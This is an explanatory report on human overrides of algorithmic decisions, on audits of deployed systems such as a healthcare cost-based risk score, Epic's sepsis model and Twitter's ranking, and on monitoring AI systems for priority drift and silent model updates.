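The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have alone, but this relies on statistical modelling and is weaker evidence than the comparison with teams who had no score. The evidence on equality is also tentative. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but this could have been chance, and only 4% of the children were Black.

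### Hiring managers and retail merchants

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, avoided the selective labels problem by comparing managers with one another. They studied 15 firms that hired for similar low-skilled service jobs and had introduced an online test. The test rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

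The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for the ratings of the people who had applied. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better people. Length of stay matters a great deal to these firms because half their workers left within 99 days, and several weeks of that time went on paid training.

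The researchers had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of those hired, and they found no sign that exceptions improved it. This makes bias or poor judgement a more likely explanation than managers accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

The data do not include job offers, which is an important weakness. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the researchers would have counted an exception that the manager did not choose to make. A manager in a town where good applicants have better options could therefore seem to make more exceptions than they did. Hoffman and colleagues used several statistical checks to limit the problem, but they did not randomly vary how much discretion managers had.

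Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, report that merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. This is likely because the tool has little sales history for new products, while merchants may have heard what customers and garages are asking for. The retailer could therefore do better by limiting discretion to newer products than by banning it.

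### Advisers, caseworkers and recruiters

Recent studies cover jobs in which staff have several legitimate aims. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined a randomised trial of intensive advising at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and specially trained advisers, five over the course of the trial, decided how to help them. The programme raised the graduation rate by 7% after six years. It had no significant benefit at the other ten institutions that tried it, so the software alone is unlikely to explain the success at Georgia State.

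The researchers tested whether advisers' actions were related to students' later results in ways that the data available to an algorithm could not explain. They found such a relationship for five of the 20 kinds of action. On that basis, they estimate that advisers plausibly used knowledge the software lacked to target two in three of their actions. Advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances.

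The qualification "plausibly" matters because, as Schechtman and colleagues prove, observational data alone cannot establish expert targeting. If tutoring works and advisers offer it to students at random, the students who receive it will do better, so tutoring will pass the test although nobody targeted it. The researchers also lacked the software's past risk predictions, so the study examines the use of extra knowledge rather than overrides of particular recommendations.

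In homelessness services, a shortage of beds may prevent staff from overriding a system. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can override the standard rule only a limited number of times. Suppose she has one override left and two decisions to make. At the second decision, there is a 50% chance that the rule will choose the right household; otherwise, an override will gain 10 units on average. Saving the override is therefore worth 5 units, and she should use it now only if it gains more than that. If a few cases offer very large gains, she should usually wait for one of them.

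Records from St. Louis show that caseworkers departed from the usual pattern in favour of a type of accommodation more often when places in it had recently become free. Overrides also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The researchers inferred the standard rule from past decisions, so an "override" here means an unusual assignment, not necessarily a rejected recommendation. These patterns show that override rates can change for reasons unrelated to the system, which matters to anyone who treats those rates as a warning sign. They don't show whether the households benefited.

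Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable candidates. Since 2023, the system has first shown them a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The researchers compared how often qualified men and women reached each stage of the process. Recruiters searching by themselves treated the sexes more equally than the algorithm did, and those who considered the recommendations before searching produced the most equal lists.

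Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender, so recruiters probably did not deliberately balance their lists. Recruiters also chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it seemed. The vacancies where they used them may have been easier to fill with a balanced group. Jobindex has no data on who got the jobs, so the study cannot show whether fairer lists led to fairer hiring.

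### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. The bail study compares judges who have an algorithm with the algorithm alone, while the main result in the child-protection trial compares teams that have a score with teams that do not. People can do better with a system than without it and still do worse than the system alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues found in their meta-analysis.

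Staff also differ in how much useful information they have. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a prosecutor. The hotline workers had the caller's account, and the Georgia State advisers held about ten meetings per student. But more information does not guarantee better overrides. Hiring managers could interview applicants, and their exceptions still went badly.

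Feedback may help people learn which information to trust. When a released defendant is arrested again, the new case generally goes to a different judge, so the first judge may never hear of it. The hiring managers were recruiters who probably did not supervise the people they hired, whereas advisers saw the same students repeatedly. Angelova and colleagues propose giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who committed misconduct. This might improve their judgement, but it would not cover the people they detained unnecessarily, and it could make them too cautious. None of these studies tested whether feedback improves overrides.

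Incentives can push decisions either way. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the law protected them from blame. A recruiter who will not have to train a replacement loses little if she hires someone she likes and that person leaves after a month. In Allegheny County, workers closed about a third of the cases labelled mandatory, although doing so required a supervisor's approval, so an approval requirement does not always stop staff from acting on their doubts.

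Whether an override counts as a success can depend on the outcome used to judge it. In a hypothetical case, an agency can visit only one of two families.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that the child is removed from home | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of serious injury without a visit | 10% | 8% |
| Chance of serious injury after a visit | 9% | 3% |

Suppose a score that predicts removal from home ranks Family A above Family B, but a visit would reduce the chance of injury by one percentage point in Family A and five in Family B. If a worker visits Family B, an agency that judges her by how many of the children she picks are later removed will record a mistake. Grimon and Mills think the social workers in their study may have made choices like this, considering how much a visit would help as well as how much danger a child was in. Pokharel and colleagues describe a similar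 conflict in homelessness services, where official rules favour the most vulnerable household but managers may judge staff by how many households stay housed.

Angelova and colleagues say their method suits decisions with a known and well-measured objective, and would be harder to apply to others, such as sentencing and college admissions. Bail is unusual because the law excludes other aims. A judge makes an error by that legal standard if she releases a slightly riskier defendant so that he can keep his job. But a college may not be making an error when it admits a student with lower predicted grades because she would contribute to campus life.

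Staff could use this argument to excuse any bad override, so an organisation needs to check it. Hoffman and colleagues checked it by looking for higher output among workers hired against the test's advice. This was relatively easy because the workers did a single task and did not depend on one another. In a hospital or a school, the benefit of an override might be a lighter workload for a colleague or greater trust from a family, and the organisation would have to measure these before it could tell good overrides from bad ones.

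## Audits that test whether a system serves its stated purpose

Staff can correct a system case by case without finding out what is wrong with it, as the call workers in Allegheny County did. Auditors look for the fault by comparing many cases with criteria chosen in advance, so their findings depend heavily on those criteria.

### The stages of an internal audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a five-stage procedure for companies to audit their own systems before launch. The team, mostly from Google, illustrates the procedure with an imaginary consultancy. One client wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in a photo booth, and another wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

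In the first stage, *scoping*, the product team gives the auditors its requirements and a statement of the principles the product should meet. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact, covering who could be harmed and how badly. They hardly examine the software at this stage. Raji and colleagues want the ethical review to include independent specialists and people from marginalised groups, since developers often can't see their own assumptions.

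In the *mapping* stage, the auditors record who built each part of the system and interview them. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. With the child-abuse tool, a false alarm could break up a family that might have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The interviewers should also record any values that the system's metrics leave out.

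The auditors then *collect documents*, using a checklist of what the product team should have produced. The checklist includes a model card, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which explains where the data came from. If documents are missing, the auditors can write them or make the team do so. The review cannot begin until the checklist is complete, so a team with poor records may delay its launch.

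During *testing*, the auditors try to make the system fail. They might give the child-abuse tool a range of invented profiles to see whether it has learned to associate risk with race or poverty. They record the results in a risk chart, which combines the likelihood of each failure with its severity.

In the last stage, *reflection*, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage, agree a repair plan with the engineers and write a summary report. A design history file holds all the documents so that people can reconstruct the main decisions later. The photo booth company might retrain its detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off by default and go ahead. The consultancy might stall or cancel the child-abuse project.

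This is the clearest point at which an audit can stop a launch, but Raji and colleagues do not give the auditors a veto. The auditors present their findings, and the company's leaders decide whether to launch. If leaders are free to ignore the report, the auditors lack the standing that banking supervisors require for effective challenge.

The procedure also has no pass mark. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how nearly equal a system's performance must be across groups, but they leave the answer to future standards. A company could at least write down its own threshold during scoping, before the results give anyone a reason to loosen it. Both clients are imaginary, so the framework is a reasoned proposal without evidence that companies using it launch fewer harmful products. Raji and colleagues cite the good record of internal audits in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals,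 but regulators there impose other checks as well.

### Comparing the proxy with the goal

The care-management score that predicted patients' costs was already in use across the United States when Obermeyer and colleagues audited it. A large academic hospital gave them records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They could link each patient's score, *R*, to the following year's costs, *C*, and health, *H*. For each outcome they asked whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same average result:

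E[*C* | *R*, Black] = E[*C* | *R*, White]

E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White].

The first equation roughly held, since Black patients in the top 5% of scores cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The second equation did not hold, since at the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

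A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, since patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The researchers therefore also compared blood pressure, cholesterol and laboratory signs of diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the same score, Black patients were in worse health on all of these measures.

To estimate how many patients the bias affected, the researchers simulated a score without it. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally healthy near the cut-off. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure comes from a simulation rather than a trained model, so it is more useful for gauging the size of the problem than for predicting what a corrected model would achieve.

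In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. The table shows what each model's top 3% accounted for among patients held out of training.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
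| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group selected. The new group accounted for somewhat less of the hospital's spending, which may matter to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished their analysis. The manufacturer repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

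That result came from an experiment on the manufacturer's data. Obermeyer and colleagues describe an unpaid collaboration that aimed to put the improvements into a future version. The company's public response was more defensive. According to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, New York regulators wrote in October 2019 to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sells the score, and told it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

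Both sides could be right, because UnitedHealth compared the score with its objective and the regulators compared it with patients' needs. A statement of purpose written at the scoping stage would have made it harder to switch between these two standards.

The audit did not test the programme's assumption that the sickest patients gain most from a care manager. It also covered only patients who had insurance and a primary care doctor at one hospital system, so it could not show how the score would work for people with less access to care.

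Other suppliers can run the same test. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, applied the study's definition of bias to two of its own models for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and found no sign of bias. Those models use diagnoses, which makes the result plausible, but the firm had an obvious interest in finding no bias. A customer with its own patient records could check the result.

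### Checking performance on site

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

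In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at their hospital. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that they excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. The model's AUC was 0.63.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 cases. Staff would therefore have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. They would often have known about the sepsis already, since only 183 of the patients the model detected had not received timely antibiotics. Those 183 patients were about one in 38 of those who triggered an alert.

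The gap between the two AUCs came mainly from how each side defined success. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its model therefore learned to predict sepsis that staff had noticed, but hospitals want warnings about sepsis that staff have not yet noticed. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

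Tests at other hospitals gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the original model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Hospitals could not have predicted how well the model would work for them from an audit at any one other hospital.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems, with the old version running silently in the background. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

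The sepsis model still produced many false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. In 1,000 visits at Michigan, about 41 patients would have sepsis. The model would catch 25 of them and falsely flag another 163, so 13% of flagged patients would have sepsis. The highest share at any site was 26%.

Catching 60% of cases required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients than it intended, or send its nurses too many alerts.

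The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they were counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of cases there. A hospital manager who wants to know what share of septic patients will get a warning needs the lower figure.

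An audit's results also depend on whether it counts visits or individual scores. An audit that counts visits treats a prediction as correct if the patient's score crosses the threshold at any point before sepsis begins. But a nurse who receives an alert wants to know whether the patient is about to become ill. When Wong and colleagues tested how well each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. Over the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true case.

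Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 visits in 2024, for which the software stored scores without showing them to clinicians. Hiding the scores avoided a weakness in the four-site study, where alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived.

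Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits. Using a definition common in clinical research, they found 5,832 cases and the model had an AUC of 0.89. Using one from the rules for reporting hospital quality, they found 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94. Using one for public health surveillance, they found 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85. A supplier or a hospital could therefore make the model look better or worse by choosing the definition, without changing the model's scores.

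The researchers also excluded scores calculated after staff first ordered a lactate test, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Under the research definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Excluding scores calculated after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures caused no similar drop. Part of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore come from doctors' suspicions, although excluding scores may also have changed which patients the researchers were comparing.

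The hospitals could do these audits without Epic's code. They needed stored scores, accurate times for tests and treatments, and analysts who could define sepsis independently of the supplier. However, the four-site study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so the study could not count patients whose sepsis nobody treated. The study also did not test whether alerts saved lives.

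Epic released a second version of the system that addressed several of the critics' concerns. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using it, but more than 100 were still using the first version.

### Comparing a ranking with what users say they want

Auditors of a social media company have to ask users which posts were worth reading, because the company has no record of this, whereas a hospital can eventually find out who had sepsis. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) took this approach to Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering for two minutes.

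In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each user and temporarily hid them. The researchers also used Twitter's data service to fetch the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then read all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel.

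The chronological list was the baseline. If the algorithm's selection was angrier than that list, the user's choice of accounts could not fully explain the difference. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which limited their freedom to pick out striking results.

The differences below are in standard deviations (SD) of the ratings in the chronological list. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological tweets (0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and were more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD).

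Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly more than the chronological list overall, by 0.06 SD, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. An audit that reported only the overall average would have shown a small success. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so the company's usual measure did not reveal the problem with political tweets either.

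As a remedy, Milli and colleagues also tried taking the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and picking the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents, which people also wanted to see, remained about as common.

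The researchers got better results when they broke ties in users' preferences by choosing tweets that weren't hostile to opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The test used only 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected, so the company might get different results from its much larger supply of tweets.

The audit covered two weeks and only the top of each list. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The algorithm also influences whom people follow and what authors write, so the chronological list was not a completely neutral baseline. Milli and colleagues therefore could not measure the algorithm's effects over several years, and they note that other experiments have not found lasting effects of ranking algorithms on users' political attitudes.

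The study showed that Twitter's ranking did not give users the political tweets they said they wanted. Twitter had no obligation to the researchers to treat providing those tweets as the ranking's purpose, and the study reports no resulting change to the ranking.

### Inside and outside auditors

Raji and colleagues argue that outside auditors can usually see only a system's outputs, while insiders can examine its training data and earlier versions. In the Twitter audit, the outside researchers could see which tweets the algorithm selected but not which ones it left out, and they depended on Twitter's data service for their baseline.

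The two medical audits fit it less well. Obermeyer and colleagues worked independently of the manufacturer but had the score's inputs and the patients' outcomes, because a customer held both. The sepsis auditors worked for hospitals that used the model. A customer often has better evidence than the supplier about what happened after a decision, and can test the system without the supplier's permission if its contract allows.

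Customers' managers may also not welcome an audit showing that software doesn't work after they have paid for it and trained staff to use it. Mass General Brigham reduced this pressure by testing the sepsis model before any ward relied on it, so the result could still affect the decision to launch. By contrast, the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had already switched their alerts to the new version.

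Suppliers do not always overstate accuracy. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version of its sepsis model, which broadly agrees with the range of 0.82 to 0.92 that Wong and colleagues reported. The large disagreement over the first version arose when Epic and the hospital used different definitions of sepsis. An organisation given a supplier's accuracy figure should therefore ask what counted as a correct prediction, and at what point in a patient's care, before it asks who did the calculation.

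Good access also does little to help an auditor who never questions the system's objective. The manufacturer of the care-management score had data on millions of patients and could repeat the outsiders' analysis once they had shown it what to look for. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer says he hopes developers will run basic checks like this before a product reaches a patient. Insiders are best placed to run them, but they work for the same employer as the people whose work they judge, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge.

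*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes a mixed team of internal and outside auditors for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. A chief audit executive inside the company would lead the work and bring in the outside auditors, and team members would have different levels of access to confidential information. The paper argues that this would protect secrets while keeping the audit independent and credible to outsiders, but it gives no results from companies that have tried it.

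The same proposal distinguishes audits of a model from audits of the larger system around it and of the company's governance. Testing the model gives the most direct evidence of what it can do, but the wider audits cover more risks and stay relevant for longer. In the sepsis case, a hospital would need both. A test of the model can establish that 13% of flagged patients have sepsis, but someone also has to find out whether nurses have time to check the other 87%, and who is responsible for replacing a version that failed its audit five years ago.

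## Monitoring for changes in what a system prioritises

An audit describes a system as it was on the day of the test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines how long such a description stays accurate for language models that organisations rent from a provider. In September 2025, Facchini had four models decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much, changing only the founder's name and university. All four gave more money to founders from elite universities. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn another from the service Facchini was using. The remaining model was still available under the same name, but the extra money it gave founders from elite universities had fallen by about a fifth.

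The replacement models also favoured elite founders, but the size of the bias no longer matched the 2025 audit. Only one model could be compared under the same name, so the study cannot show how common such changes are. An organisation that relies on a system like this has to notice changes between audits and work out whether the system is treating the same cases differently (priority drift) or receiving different cases (data drift).

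### A written purpose, a change log and a panel of cases

To tell whether a system's priorities have drifted, people need a record of what its owners intended. A hospital with a care-management score might write that the programme is for patients who would benefit most from a nurse, and that the hospital would rather offer three unnecessary places than miss one patient in need. It can then turn these statements into pairs of cases. For example, a patient with five chronic conditions and low bills should rank above one with a single condition and high bills. If an update reverses that order, anyone can see that the system's priorities have changed.

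The organisation also needs a log of every change. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of the 2011 banking guidance issued by the US deposit insurer, the FDIC, says that only approved people should be able to alter a model's code and that banks should log all changes. For systems built on language models, *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) counts an edited prompt, a changed threshold or a new tool as a new version, as well as any update that a provider makes behind an unchanged name. It also treats a system that remembers earlier cases as a new version after each case, unless someone freezes its memory. The log should include changes that managers make to cut-offs for staffing reasons.

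A change log is more useful alongside a count of results. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes a hospital system where drug pumps suddenly stopped receiving infusion rates from electronic orders. Recent software upgrades were the cause, but people dismissed that explanation until the pump records showed over 900 failures in two weeks, compared with 80 to 90 in the previous two months.

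Analysts also need a *reference panel*, a fixed set of cases that they run through every version of the system. The hospital might store the records of 200 past patients exactly as the system received them. Half could be a random sample, and the rest could include patients near the cut-offs, past mistakes and the pairs that show the system's trade-offs. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set whenever the model, the prompts, the search ranking method or the document collection changes.

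Analysts should also keep the panel's format fixed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested language models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and found that the largest effect came from a candidate's position in a list, not from the race or gender their name suggested. A hospital that reshuffled its panel could therefore mistake the effect of the new order for a change in the system.

Before each replay, the team should write down which decisions ought to stay the same and which may change, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) advises for financial software. Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that an unexpected result was an improvement.

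### Comparing versions case by case

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures the difference between two versions as the probability that a case gets a different outcome:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)].

Here *x* is a case, and *g*ₜ(*x*) and *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*) are its outcomes under the old and new versions. On a panel, *D* is the share of cases whose outcome changed, and these are the cases for staff to read. A value above zero is not in itself a failure, since the update may have corrected mistakes.

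Reading the cases on which the two versions disagree matters because totals can hide a change. Suppose the old version recommends a nurse visit for 40 of 200 patients. The new version also recommends 40 visits, but it drops 20 of the original patients and adds 20 others. The versions therefore disagree on 40 of the 200 patients, so *D*, the share of cases on which they disagree, is 20%. If the dropped patients are mostly those with low bills, the hospital has found priority drift.

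Some systems give different answers to the same case even when nobody has changed them. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) reports that a small OpenAI model deciding complaints made the same decision 97.2% of the time when given identical texts on a later date. At that rate, about six of 200 panel cases would change without an update. Analysts should therefore run the old version several times first to see how much variation is normal.

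Even if none of 100 randomly chosen cases changes, the true share among similar patients could still be as high as 3%. The panel uses stored inputs, so it may also miss faults that arise before a record reaches the system. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) list changes to codes and data fields among the common causes of faulty medical alerts. To catch such faults, the hospital should also put a few test patients through the whole process, starting from the original medical record.

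Test panels also go out of date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which discusses software that writes code, warns that a test set can end up representing only old ways of working. It recommends giving the set a named owner and running the old and new sets side by side for a while, because replacing the old one without notice makes it impossible to compare later scores with earlier ones.

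### What the stability index can and cannot show

Many organisations monitor the mix of a system's inputs or outputs instead of replaying cases. A common measure, especially in credit scoring, is the *population stability index*, or PSI. If *b* is the old share of a category and *a* is the new share, then

PSI = Σ (*a* − *b*)·ln(*a*/*b*),

where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up the results for all categories. Suppose the hospital's system recommends no follow-up, a phone call or a nurse visit, and the mix changes between January and June.

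| Recommendation | January (*b*) | June (*a*) | (*a* − *b*)·ln(*a*/*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No follow-up | 50% | 35% | 0.0535 |
| Phone call | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Nurse visit | 20% | 35% | 0.0839 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.1374 |

The index is about 0.14. It would be the same if the mix had moved from the June figures to the January ones, so it shows the size of a change but not its direction. It also doesn't show why the mix changed. The hospital may have taken over a clinic with older patients who need more visits, or a software update may have made the system more likely to recommend visits for everyone.

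Comparing recommendations for the panel can distinguish these explanations. Suppose the January version recommended no follow-up for 100 of the 200 panel patients, a phone call for 60 and a visit for 40. If the June version gives each of them the same recommendation as before, the change probably came from the new patients. If it recommends no follow-up for 70, a phone call for 60 and a visit for 70, the system has changed.

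| Mix of live recommendations | Replayed panel | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Data drift |
| Changed | Changed | Priority drift, perhaps with data drift |
| Same | Changed | Priority drift, offset by a change in the cases |
| Same | Same | Neither, at least for cases like those in the panel |

The situation in the third row is easy to miss. If patients become sicker while an update makes the system stricter, managers may be reassured by a steady chart even though patients who would have received a visit in January no longer do.

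### Keeping the old version running

Often both the patients and the system have changed. To separate the effects, analysts can run the June patients through the January version. Suppose the system recommended visits for 20% of patients in January and 35% in June, and the January version would have recommended them for 28% of the June patients. The rise from 20% to 28% then comes from the change in patients, and the rise from 28% to 35% comes from the new version. Running January's patients through the new version could give a somewhat different split, because an update may affect older patients more than younger ones.

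After an update, the hospital can keep the old version running without showing staff its output, as four health systems did when they compared two versions of Epic's sepsis model. This shows what the old version would have recommended, but not what would have happened to patients if staff had followed it. To learn that, the hospital could randomly assign a small share of patients to a comparison group for whom staff still see the old version's recommendations. Outside events such as a flu outbreak would affect both groups, so a lasting difference between their results probably comes from the update.

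Members of a comparison group miss out on any improvement, so a hospital would need to set an end date. It also shouldn't withhold the repair of a known dangerous fault from patients. The FDIC's text recommends the less intrusive method of testing the original and adjusted models' forecasts against what later happened. If the adjusted model does no better, it probably needs further changes before it replaces the original.

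### Updates without notice

These comparisons assume that the organisation knows when a new version arrives. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their own AI models. Five documented a way for customers to stay on a chosen version, but only two published a list of which version each general model name currently refers to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they receive is the one the company tested for safety. One name, "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases in 19 months.

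Facchini found that providers publicly promised between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model, though a large customer may negotiate better terms. Providers missed their own deadlines in both cases that could be checked. Better arrangements are feasible. For example, Abraham and Bucknall note that Replicate, a hosting company, labels each model version with a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can check whether the model has changed.

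Customers can also check for changes themselves. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and some providers disclose the highest of these probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 online model services every hour for more than four months and tracked the returned probabilities. They detected at least 36 likely changes. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training, and checking one service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

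The method is sensitive to any change, including new hardware, so an alarm does not show whether the system's priorities have changed. It also works only where a provider discloses the probabilities, which 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace did. For those services, the method is an inexpensive way to decide when to replay the panel. The organisation can replay the panel on a schedule for the others.

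It should also save the panel's outputs each time. Once a provider retires a model, nobody can run it again, and the saved outputs are the only remaining baseline.

### Systems that learn from their own decisions

Retraining can shift a system's priorities without anyone deciding to change them. Suppose a city makes 100 food hygiene inspections a year in two districts, North and South, and 20% of premises in each break the rules. For historical reasons, inspectors make 60 visits in the North and 40 in the South, so they find 12 violations in the North and 8 in the South. Software trained on the number of recorded violations will rank the North as riskier. If each year the city then moves ten more visits to the higher-ranked district, after three years inspectors will find 18 violations in 90 visits to the North and 2 in 10 visits to the South. The records seem to support the ranking more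 strongly each year, even though the violation rate is still 20% in both districts.

In a *feedback loop*, a system's output affects the data that developers use to train its next version. Facchini cites research showing that a one-time bias test misses bias that builds up this way. A panel can reveal the problem, but only if analysts compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one. If a review starts when 5% of cases change, and each retraining changes 3%, no single update will trigger it, but after four updates up to 12% of cases may have changed.

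The city could fix the problem in this example by training the software on violations per visit instead of total violations. That is not enough when software selects individual premises, because inspectors learn nothing about premises they never visit. The city could therefore choose ten premises at random to visit each year, regardless of their scores. Some visits would be wasted, but they would show how often low-ranked premises break the rules.

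A similar loop arises when developers train a system on staff decisions as if they were always correct. If staff accept 93% of recommendations, most of the training data will repeat what the previous version recommended. When staff accept wrong recommendations because of automation bias, the next version would be trained to repeat those mistakes. To avoid this, the organisation could have staff decide a sample of cases before they see any recommendation, and use those decisions for training and testing.

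### What overrides can reveal

The 2011 banking guidance, which the Federal Reserve and other agencies replaced in April 2026, treated each override as a sign that a model had a limitation or was not working as intended. It told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how they turned out. It said that a model often needs revision if overrides are frequent or consistently improve results.

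Frequent overrides suggest that staff keep meeting cases the model handles badly. Overrides that consistently improve results, even rare ones, suggest that staff know something useful that the model lacks, which developers may be able to add.

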